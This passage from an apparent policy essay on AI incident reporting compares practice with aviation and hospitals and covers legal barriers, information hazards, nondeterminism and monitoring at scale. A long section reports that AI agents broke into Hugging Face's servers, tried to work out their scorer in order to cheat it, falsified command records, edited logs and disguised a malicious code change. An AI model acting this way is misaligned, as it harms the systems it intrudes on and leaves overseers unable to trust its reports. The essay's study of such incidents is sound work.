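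Competition law is therefore a weak reason to withhold an ordinary incident report, but a better reason to be careful about who attends meetings on incidents and what they discuss. Officials can't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. That suit is about the pace of development, but a plaintiff in such a case could argue that regular meetings about incidents gave competitors an opportunity to agree on other things.

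A neutral receiver would help by collecting each developer's reports and passing on the flaw but not the launch date. The developers could describe the arrangement to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would object.

Congress could also write an exemption, as it did for cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange warnings and defensive measures. Its terms would probably have covered OpenAI's warning about Artifactory, but they would not cover a warning that a model invents earnings figures, because that doesn't involve an attack on a computer. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models, which Felstead supports.

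### Lawsuits and investors

Lawyers who sue a developer can demand relevant documents from other companies, so sending an incident report to five rivals gives them five more places to look for it. Fear that lawyers would obtain reports visibly changed what hospital staff wrote. For AI, the evidence of such an effect is still mainly advice from lawyers, such as Holland & Knight's warning about liability and private litigation. The barrier is real but not unique to AI, and a legal privilege for incident reports would lower it.

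Investors are a more immediate concern for a developer that is preparing to sell shares to the public. A candid report could lower the share price, but if the company stays quiet and the failure comes out after the sale, shareholders may sue over the omission. Chincholikar and Chawla cite studies showing that announcements of cyber breaches affect share prices and that managers sometimes delay bad news. These studies make the concern plausible, but they don't measure how investors react to AI incidents.

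Chincholikar and Chawla's own study checked whether already public AI failures appeared in companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

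| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The seven incidents in the first two rows make up 2.3% of the total. Zillow disclosed about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors disclosed a $478 million item related to its suspended robotaxi service. Four of the seven appeared in passages about legal proceedings or contingent liabilities. The filings contained nothing specific about any of the 57 generative AI errors. Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of 278 cases.

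The result holds up fairly well. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a disclosure and found no disclosures that their search had missed. Four companies account for most of the sample, but 92.5% of the remaining incidents were still undisclosed after removing the five companies with the most incidents. The row for legal consequences is the weakest part. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications, so the true total could be five rather than seven.

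The study's database is built from media coverage, so the 300 failures were already public, and the study doesn't show that companies hid them. Companies must disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and many of the incidents probably wouldn't. The study also didn't cover earnings calls, press releases, company blogs or private companies such as OpenAI. It shows that securities filings are a poor substitute for an incident reporting system, but not how often fear of investors keeps an internal failure secret.

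*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, OReilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for the SEC to define which AI incidents are material, in guidance modelled on its 2023 rule for cyber incidents. Its examples include systematic model failures and errors that a company must correct for many customers. Companies would then disclose more large failures in their filings, but they would still leave out near misses, which seldom cost enough to matter to investors.

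### Aviation has to keep secrets too

Aviation's exchanges also depend on keeping information from outsiders. On October 28, 2026, the FAA finalised an order that shields safety information from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. The order covers what companies and other outside participants voluntarily give to the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry, including their safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The FAA reasoned that participants might not share sensitive information if it could later become public.

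Airports have made the same complaint. Todd Hauptli, who heads the American Association of Airport Executives, told a Senate hearing that pilots, controllers and others sometimes withhold safety information from airports because airports are subject to open-records laws. Without that information, an airport may not know about a problem it could fix, such as a confusing marking. The association told AVweb that fear of liability and retribution also discourages sharing. It wants Congress to bar airports from releasing the data they collect for safety management.

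The saying about airlines describes their willingness to talk to one another, not to the public. A US agency that collected AI incident reports would face the same problem, and a rival developer could file a records request as easily as a journalist could. The FAA's order would be a sensible starting point for protecting those reports. It doesn't protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and it lets the FAA publish de-identified findings. With such protection, citizens would still lose some of their ability to check on the regulator, which is a substantial drawback when the public already has so little information about AI companies.

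### What developers already exchange

AI developers share some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the findings. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a site where companies can confidentially report malicious acts such as tampering with a model or cloning a voice, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

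These arrangements show that rivalry and competition law don't prevent all sharing. But a company can more easily report an outside attacker than a failure of its own model. The attacker threatens every developer, and the company needn't admit a mistake or reveal what an unreleased model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models in their tests, so neither had to reveal the abilities of an unreleased one. Felstead notes that very few details are public about how the forum's members share information, so outsiders can't tell how far the agreement covers the members' own failures.

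The events of 2026 suggest that it didn't carry the most useful warnings, or that nobody acted on them. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's public disclosure, and Google learned about the problem with Gemini from Irregular. Irregular told all the affected developers, much as an aircraft manufacturer can warn every airline that flies a faulty model. Testing firms and other shared suppliers could do this routinely, because they see the same failure at several companies and don't compete with any of them.

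A supplier can warn only its own customers, though, and an industry body may warn only its members. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's proposed waiver would let a small group of companies write the rules. His objection also applies to warnings, which may not reach companies outside the group. Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents had probed as early as May, wasn't on the forum's 2025 list of members.

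## Handling reports of deliberate misuse

Even a developer that trusts the receiver and isn't worried about rivals may not want to describe how someone got its model to do harm, because a reader could copy the method. ASRS rarely has this problem because it excludes crimes. NASA lists hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples, and refers reports of such crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA.

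The exclusion keeps people from using the programme to escape punishment for a crime. It also means that nearly everything ASRS publishes concerns honest error. Someone who wanted to bring down an aircraft would gain very little from learning that two charts disagree about a holding pattern, so NASA can leave its database open to everyone. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) lists journalists, lawyers and manufacturers among the users, who make more than 21,000 searches a year.

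ASRS publishes some accounts of deliberate bad behaviour. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2020) is a sample of crews' reports about disruptive passengers. Publishing these reports doesn't teach readers how to cause harm, since passengers can be disruptive without any special knowledge, and the same is true of hospital reports about falls and wrong doses.

Many AI incidents involve someone who meant harm or got around a safeguard. For example, a user may get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. The developer needs to know how the user did it to fix the weakness, but the same details could help someone else repeat it.

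It would be a mistake to exclude crimes, as ASRS does. The people who report misuse of a model will mostly be witnesses, such as an employee who found it in the logs. The exclusion would also discard some of the most useful cases of 2026, since a person who broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft rules for SAFE, which take the opposite approach from ASRS: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

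An AI incident reporting system could instead deny protection to a reporter who meant harm, but still accept reports about other people who did. Similarly, in international aviation, states may lift the protection of safety information when there is evidence that somebody intended damage or knew it would probably result, according to *ICAO Laws and Regulations*.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a name for true information that is dangerous to spread. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Three of the kinds he describes matter for incident reports:

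- A data hazard comes from specific details. Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an AI report it might be the full record of a conversation in which a user got past a safeguard.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person can work out the details. Simply learning that something is possible may be enough to make someone try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. An attacker has countless options, and a list of the most damaging ones saves a long search.

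De-identification does not reduce any of these hazards, because the danger lies in the account of how the failure happened, which is also what other developers need. Removing the record of the conversation reduces the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard. Even a summary written only for defenders carries a risk. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

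Bostrom catalogued these risks and explicitly left open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. His paper gives good reason to be careful with particular reports, but it doesn't support keeping reports secret in general.

### Weaknesses that several models share

A weakness in one company's model may also exist in its competitors' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them. Researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Other developers then don't know that their models are exposed.

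Sending the report to all the developers would solve that, but it could hurt the ones who most need it, because they are exposed from the time it circulates until they have a fix. If one developer needs a week to respond and another needs three months, publishing after a week puts the slower developer's users at risk. Copies of open-weight models may never get a fix, because the developer can't update them.

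The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 5% for five developers and about 70% for 120 organisations, roughly the size of the coalition behind SAFE. The 1% is only an illustration, and some organisations are much more careful than others. Still, a report of this kind shouldn't go to every member of a large exchange.

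Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that storing the reports in one place also creates a target for thieves. Their reporting system, FLARE-AI, keeps no central copies. The person who found the flaw creates a report and chooses which developers and other organisations receive it. This gives thieves less to steal, but the recipients have to notice for themselves when several reports describe the same weakness.

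### What software, aviation security and biology assume

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately, wait while the maker fixes it, and then publish. This is called coordinated disclosure. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maker can't delay the fix indefinitely. The practice assumes that a fix is possible and that someone can say when it is ready.

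OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software. OpenAI doesn't commit to a strict timetable, but it may publish if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, if the maker doesn't respond or if the public interest requires it. The flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory suited this practice well because the maker could fix the software.

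The agents' readiness to look for such flaws is harder to correct. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, said that when a model uses access it shouldn't have reached, "there's no patch to issue". That is a little overstated, because a developer can retrain the model, restrict its access or block certain requests. But the model may behave differently when the situation changes slightly, so the developer often can't be sure that it has fixed the weakness. Any publication date that depends on a fix is therefore a matter of judgement, and the developer has an interest in delaying that judgement.

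Aviation deals with deliberate attacks through a separate system. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to report every seizure or attempted seizure of an aircraft to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, as soon as possible after the incident is over. ICAO's *Reporting of Acts of Unlawful Interference* notes that the reporting form is in a restricted security manual. ICAO's *Incident Reporting Guidance and Taxonomy* explains that states must also have their own process for reporting attacks, and preparations for them, to the relevant authorities.

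Separate reporting systems for security and safety work when people can tell early which kind of incident they face. A hijacking is easy to distinguish from a misread chart. But Alibaba's team first thought its own agent's activity was a conventional security problem, and Hugging Face couldn't know that the attack on it had begun as another company's test. If AI had separate systems, both incidents might have been reported to the wrong one.

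*Reporting of Aviation Security Occurrences and Incidents* (2025), guidance from the airlines' trade association IATA, suggests a way around this. It counts even a vulnerability that somebody noticed as an occurrence. A security official or manager then analyses the occurrence and decides whether it is an incident. An AI reporting system could similarly accept all reports through one channel and have its own staff sort them.

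In biology, the danger can last much longer than that from a software flaw, because nobody can withdraw a pathogen's genetic sequence once it is public. Biologists therefore have to ask whether to publish some details. In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish two studies of bird flu without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board wanted those details shared with scientists who had a legitimate need for them, but nobody had a workable way to decide who qualified. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both journals published the studies in full.

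That case assumed that only a fairly small group of specialists needed the details. An AI weakness may matter to thousands of businesses, and someone who wants to exploit it may need only an account with the developer. The people running an AI reporting system can still learn from the board's difficulty by deciding, before the first sensitive report arrives, who may read such reports.

### Sorting reports on arrival

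Many AI incident reports can be shared with other developers without making anyone more dangerous, such as a report that a model invented earnings figures or that a test used a fictional company with a real web address. Reports that explain how to get round a safeguard or break into a system need special handling after they arrive, but that is no reason to weaken the protection of the people who send them.

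Staff should sort reports by what a reader could do with them, not by whether anyone meant harm. An engineer's account of an honest mistake may reveal a flaw that attackers could use, while an account of deliberate misuse may teach them nothing new. Near the start of their form, Longpre and colleagues usefully ask whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. They also ask whether it has already caused harm and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

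Even possessing or submitting abuse material can be illegal, so a reporting system that collected it could put both the reporter and its own staff in legal danger. FLARE-AI therefore directs people reporting such material to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material itself. Few of the surveyed systems offer any guidance on this.

A receiver could treat the different kinds of report as follows.

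| What the report contains | Who reads all of it | What the receiver publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that an attacker couldn't use | The receiver's analysts | The de-identified narrative, on the normal schedule |
| A software flaw that its maker can fix | The analysts, the maker and any victims | The full account after the fix, or a warning sooner if attacks have begun |
| A weakness that several models may share | A few analysts and a named security contact at each affected developer | Advice on what to check, as soon as it is safe, and a fuller account after a review |
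| Material that is illegal to possess | The proper authority, not the receiver | Nothing from the material itself |

Many reports will contain both a harmless story and a dangerous detail. The receiver could publish the story and restrict the detail. In a case like OpenAI's, other developers could read about the alert in June and the advice not to stop the run, while only Artifactory's maker and affected customers saw how the agents took over the software. This would preserve most of what Billings valued in a narrative, because people's reasons for a decision seldom help an attacker.

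The traces need the most care because the trace of a successful break-in may be close to a set of instructions for repeating it. The SAFE proposal would have members preserve prompts, tool calls and credentials. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the software that records an agent's actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison works for investigators, but a reader wouldn't learn how to crash another aircraft from a flight recorder. The receiver should usually leave traces with the organisation that made them and let a few approved investigators examine them there.

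When to disclose a weakness depends partly on what attackers already know. If they are already using it, keeping it secret mostly leaves defenders uninformed, although a public warning can still alert more attackers to it. The reporter may also be about to publish. Of the reporting systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only Google's and that of CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, include a question about plans to publish. Without asking, a receiver could plan three months of work on a report that the reporter posts on social media the next day.

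### Who decides that a report is too dangerous

A developer that wants to hide an embarrassing failure could correctly call the bad publicity an information hazard, because Bostrom's definition covers harm to anybody. He notes that even a criminal faces an information hazard, from his own point of view, when the police may learn where he is. Bostrom's table includes "embarrassment hazard" and a hazard to a firm's intellectual property.

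SAFE's draft asks for a preliminary factual report within 30 days, but only "when appropriate", according to Axios. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that the exchange could also publish reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks. Delaying some of these can be justified, because a test for a weakness can show an attacker how to exploit it.

In his CircleID article, Accascina asks "safe for whom?" and argues that reports should stay confidential but their lessons should be public, with exceptions that are "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". The organisation involved could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it couldn't be the only judge of whether publication is safe. He also warns that AI development happens wherever people have model weights and computing power, so if the lessons stay inside a membership network, outsiders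 will keep making mistakes that the members already understand.

His rule would work best if a developer had to say which passage it wanted to withhold, who that passage could harm, and how. Losing customers wouldn't count as harm. An outside reviewer would then decide, and the restriction would end after, say, 90 days unless the developer made its case again. These requirements would make most excuses hard to sustain, including the excuse that disclosure would damage the developer's reputation.

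Finding the reviewers would be harder. They need enough expertise to judge a weakness they may never have seen before, and many people with that expertise work for the developers. A panel could include academics and security researchers, but each additional member increases the risk of a leak. Two or three reviewers per case would probably be enough, if the receiver chose them from a larger group and kept the developer from picking its own.

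Time limits also work less well for open-weight models. If people continue to run copies with the weakness, a developer could honestly renew the restriction for years. But attackers who study those copies may well find the weakness, so the case for secrecy should weaken with each renewal. The people running the copies can't expect a fix from the developer, so they need at least a warning to change models or add their own safeguards.

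The receiver should publish how many reports it is withholding and for how long, so that outsiders can see whether exceptions are becoming routine. It shouldn't reveal what each report is about. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

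## Investigating a failure that may not happen again

To find out why a reported failure happened, engineers usually start by trying to reproduce it. If a pilot reports that two charts disagree about a holding pattern, anyone can compare the charts and see what the pilot saw. But an engineer who gives a reported prompt to the same AI model may get a good answer, which doesn't show whether the problem is gone or the model just happened to get it right this time.

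### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. One unlikely pick can change the rest of the text. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token.

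Even then, the answers can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

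A summary on OpenAI's developer forum of the post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, says that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions before a fix for the batching effect and only one afterwards. Many such differences will be harmless rewording. But in *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems (2.5%).

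The effect is hard to predict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose answer changed from the 58th token onward when the server processed it in a batch of eight identical copies, but not in batches of 32 or 128. Hardware also affects the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results at temperature zero varied across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Higher numerical precision removed nearly all of the variation.

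Engineers can make a server's answers repeatable, but this slows the server down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that the repeatable modes of two common serving programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. Their own method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, so the slowdown may soon be a weak objection. But a developer would have to turn such a mode on before the failure, and then keep the same model, software and hardware.

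*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider can replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling anyone. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help customers notice such changes. A company can also rewrite the hidden instructions that its product adds to each prompt. A report that gives only the product's name and the user's question therefore leaves out much of what produced the answer.

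Agents are harder still to rerun because the world they act on changes. By the time anyone investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, the credentials the agents had used no longer worked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so even its own researchers couldn't run it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented investigators from repeating the incident.

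### How many attempts it takes

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, and one run doesn't affect another, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs needs 299 runs, and one that occurs in one run in 10,000 needs 29,956. Anthropic's review found break-ins in about one evaluation run in 23,500. Someone who repeated that mixture of tests would need about 70,400 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing another.

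The same arithmetic limits what a developer can claim after a fix. If a failure still occurred in 1% of runs, 300 runs in a row would be clean about 5% of the time. So 300 clean runs are decent evidence that the rate is now below 1%, but they don't show that the failure has stopped. A fix that only halved the rate, to 0.5%, would still produce 300 clean runs 22% of the time. To show that a failure is rarer than one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs.

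A developer that can launch tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July, can afford to investigate a serious failure this way. An outside researcher usually can't, especially if each run lasts several days.

A failure that is rare overall may be common in particular conditions. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the unauthorised message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. An investigator who rebuilt the board might see an agent join within a few runs, but might see none join in thousands of runs without it. Knowing what the agent had read before it failed is therefore often more useful than being able to repeat the test many times.

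### What an AI flight recorder would keep

Air crash investigators don't have to repeat the flight. They knew that the captain of TWA Flight 514 had noticed the minimum altitude because the cockpit voice recorder had preserved the crew's discussion of it.

Hospital investigators have no equivalent of a flight recorder, and they can't give a patient the same illness again to see whether a different dose would have helped, so they rely on the medical record and interviews with staff. AI therefore isn't the only field with failures that can't be repeated. AI engineers are better placed than hospital investigators if they have the trace and the original model, because they can restart the model from just before its mistake and see what it does in several hundred attempts.

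Reproducing an AI failure requires more detailed records than explaining it. Xin and colleagues treat a model's output as a function of the prompt, the random seed, the model, the software and hardware that run it, and the state of the batch, so an investigator has to control all of these to get the identical answer again. To understand what happened, an investigator can read the stored answer but also needs to know how people were supervising the system. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping this organisational context as well as the technical record.

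| What to keep | What it is for | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, hidden instructions and anything else the model read | Seeing what the model was responding to | The user, deployer and developer each have part |
| Answers, written reasoning and tool use, with exact times | Following what the model did | The developer or deployer |
| Model version, random seed, software and hardware settings | Running it again | Whoever runs the model |
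| Permissions, safeguards, alerts and who approved each change | Finding out why nobody stopped it | The developer and deployer |

Sidhu and colleagues write that deployers may not be able to keep track of everything users give a model, and that the memory systems of current agents may not be good enough for investigators to trace what happened. Aircraft recorders are also easier to secure than the records of an AI failure, because they are physical boxes that investigators can take away after a crash. The records of an AI failure are usually scattered, and the company under investigation often holds the most important ones.

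Privacy is a bigger problem with chatbot records than with cockpit recordings, which capture a few professionals at work. A chatbot's records can include details of a customer's illness or divorce, and removing names doesn't always hide who the customer is.

Cockpit voice recorders limit the intrusion on pilots' privacy by recording over old conversations. AI companies could do the same, but they would lose evidence of failures that nobody notices for months. Anthropic, for example, did not find its model's April break-in until July. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the record of an agent's actions for at least a year and delete ordinary conversations much sooner, unless somebody has reported a problem. An agent's commands can contain private information too, so access to the longer record would still need to be restricted.

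### What outside investigators found at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outsiders examine its agents' traces. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could question staff and ask for data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

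OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' runs, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that sent them, and nearly all the rest to a likely author. Other investigations should copy this check, because it lets outsiders test a company's selection of evidence without access to all its systems.

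About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning changed the explanation for the attack. Many hoped to find solutions to their tests, but METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

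The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Agents also interfered with the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, some of the recorded commands or results were false. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Agents also edited some logs they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI's systems recorded those separately. An AI recorder has to be kept where the agent can't change it, or investigators may end up studying a record that the agent falsified.

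The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. During the investigation it made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Using the model was probably a reasonable risk, because people could not have read all the material in six days, but it makes the counts less certain than they look.

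The investigation also left out much of what an air crash investigator would want to know. OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. They also excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to look for the training runs that reinforced such behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

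OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges keeping in mind, while drafting and editing, that a report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, whereas the NTSB doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted OpenAI to grant a neutral investigator "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". That is a fair standard for a serious incident, though the public still learned far more from METR's visit than it would have otherwise.

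### Whether a model can give the pilot's account

In an incident report, a pilot explains what they noticed, expected and misunderstood. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the reasoning it writes while working, which was very useful in the Hugging Face case. From the commands alone, investigators could have seen that agents were breaking into servers, but not that many of them were worried about a check that didn't exist.

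Written reasoning has some advantages over a pilot's memory, because the model writes it at the time and investigators can compare it with the recorded actions. METR found little sign that the agents were trying to disguise their reasoning, although they worked hard to disguise their actions. But a model may not write down everything that influenced its actions. Developers may also be reluctant to share the text. OpenAI limited METR's published report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property protection.

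An explanation requested afterwards is much weaker evidence. A pilot remembers the flight, but a new copy of a model has no memory of the run. If someone gives it the trace, it interprets the record like any other reader. Even during the July incident, one agent lost part of its history when its working environment reset, and later found messages it didn't remember sending.

Models can also interpret an agent's behaviour too generously. When GPT-5.6 Sol summarised how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

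Some of what investigators need was never in the model's reasoning, so even a recorder that captured every word the agents wrote would miss it. Only OpenAI's on-call staff can explain what they thought they were looking at in June and why it seemed safe to let the agents keep scanning the research network. Their account is the one that most resembles a pilot's report to ASRS.

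## Reading reports when there are billions of interactions

The three outsiders spent six days investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, and a language model did most of their reading. No reporting system could give every report that much attention. Even ASRS analyses only some of its reports in full, and AI may produce far more failures than aviation does.

ASRS received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. At that rate, it would receive about 132,000 a year. In April 2026, NASA said the monthly total was generally more than 10,000. A federal notice cited by Wiles in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* gives a figure of 100,000 a year, which is probably rounded or older.

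Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose AI systems every day. If each sends a few messages, that is around a billion interactions a day.

Suppose that one interaction in a million goes seriously wrong. At a billion interactions a day, that makes 1,000 failures a day, or 365,000 a year, nearly three times as many as the reports ASRS receives. If two experts spend an hour each on every failure, the system needs 2,000 hours of reading a day, or 250 readers working eight hours each. Because failures happen every day and readers work five days a week, the system would have to employ 350.

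At $200,000 a person, an office of that size would cost $70 million a year, which the largest AI companies could afford. But the estimate depends heavily on the failure rate. At one failure in a thousand, which may be more accurate if every invented fact counts as a failure, the work would take 250,000 readers working each day.

The readers would also have to find the failures first. Pilots notice their own mistakes and decide which to write up, so nobody at NASA searches every flight for them. Chatbot users could likewise report the failures they notice, but if one interaction in 10,000 led to a complaint, the system would receive more complaints in two days than ASRS receives reports in a year. Many would be about answers the user simply disliked.

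### When nearly every alarm is false

Software can read a billion interactions a day, but it makes mistakes. If a filter caught all 1,000 failures and wrongly flagged only 1% of normal interactions, it would raise about 10 million alarms a day, of which about one in 10,000 would be real. Checking each alarm for one minute would take about 21,000 people. The table shows how much better the filter would have to be.

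| Normal interactions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

Developers therefore use several filters in sequence. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower ones that re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and monitors that periodically go through the stored logs. If a second filter also wrongly passed 1% of the false alarms, 100,000 would remain, and a third filter with the same error rate would leave 1,000.

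This assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. All three may wrongly flag a novelist's conversation about a poisoning, for example. Each filter also misses some real failures. If each passed on 90% of the real failures it received, only 729 of the 1,000 would reach a person.

Filters work much better when the failure is easy to define, as when an agent contacts a forbidden server. Agents that work within stated limits should therefore be easier to monitor at this scale than chatbots that give advice.

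### One incident or a million

Suppose a new version of a chatbot gives the wrong dose for one drug, and a million people ask about that drug before anyone notices. The reporting system may have received a dozen reports, all caused by one fault that the developer's engineers need to fix. A health regulator, however, has to worry about up to a million patients.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. They ask the same about harm from one model that many businesses have deployed separately. The answer can have legal consequences. If the same wrong dose injures 50 people, a threshold of 50 injuries might be met if the law treats them as one incident, but not if it treats them as 50.

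The AI Incident Database partly deals with the volume of reports by classing an event as a "variant" if its causes, harms and system resemble those of an incident already on file (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). A repeated fault then takes up one main entry however often it happens. This is a sensible rule, but whoever applies it has to know the cause, which investigators may still be trying to find out.

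ASRS merges reports of the same event. But if ten crews misread the same chart on ten different days, those are ten events, and ASRS doesn't need to decide whether they are also one problem. One good report can be enough for an alert, and nine more make the alert harder to ignore.

ASRS can leave the question open because its reports are not a statistical sample. People choose whether to submit a report, and analysts then choose which reports go into the public database. NASA describes the database as holding "the most engaging, pertinent reports".

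People who run reporting programmes are still tempted to read trends into the totals. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) gathers reports from business aviation through ASAP, which airlines also use. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, ACSF took a fall in all five of the most common types of event as a sign that safety measures were working, though it promised to watch for underreporting. When reports dipped again in 2025, the foundation warned that the cause might be lower participation. AIN found that explanation more likely, because ASRS was still receiving plenty of reports. ACSF (2026) has since concluded that its data can show where risk is concentrated but can't measure how much the risk has changed.

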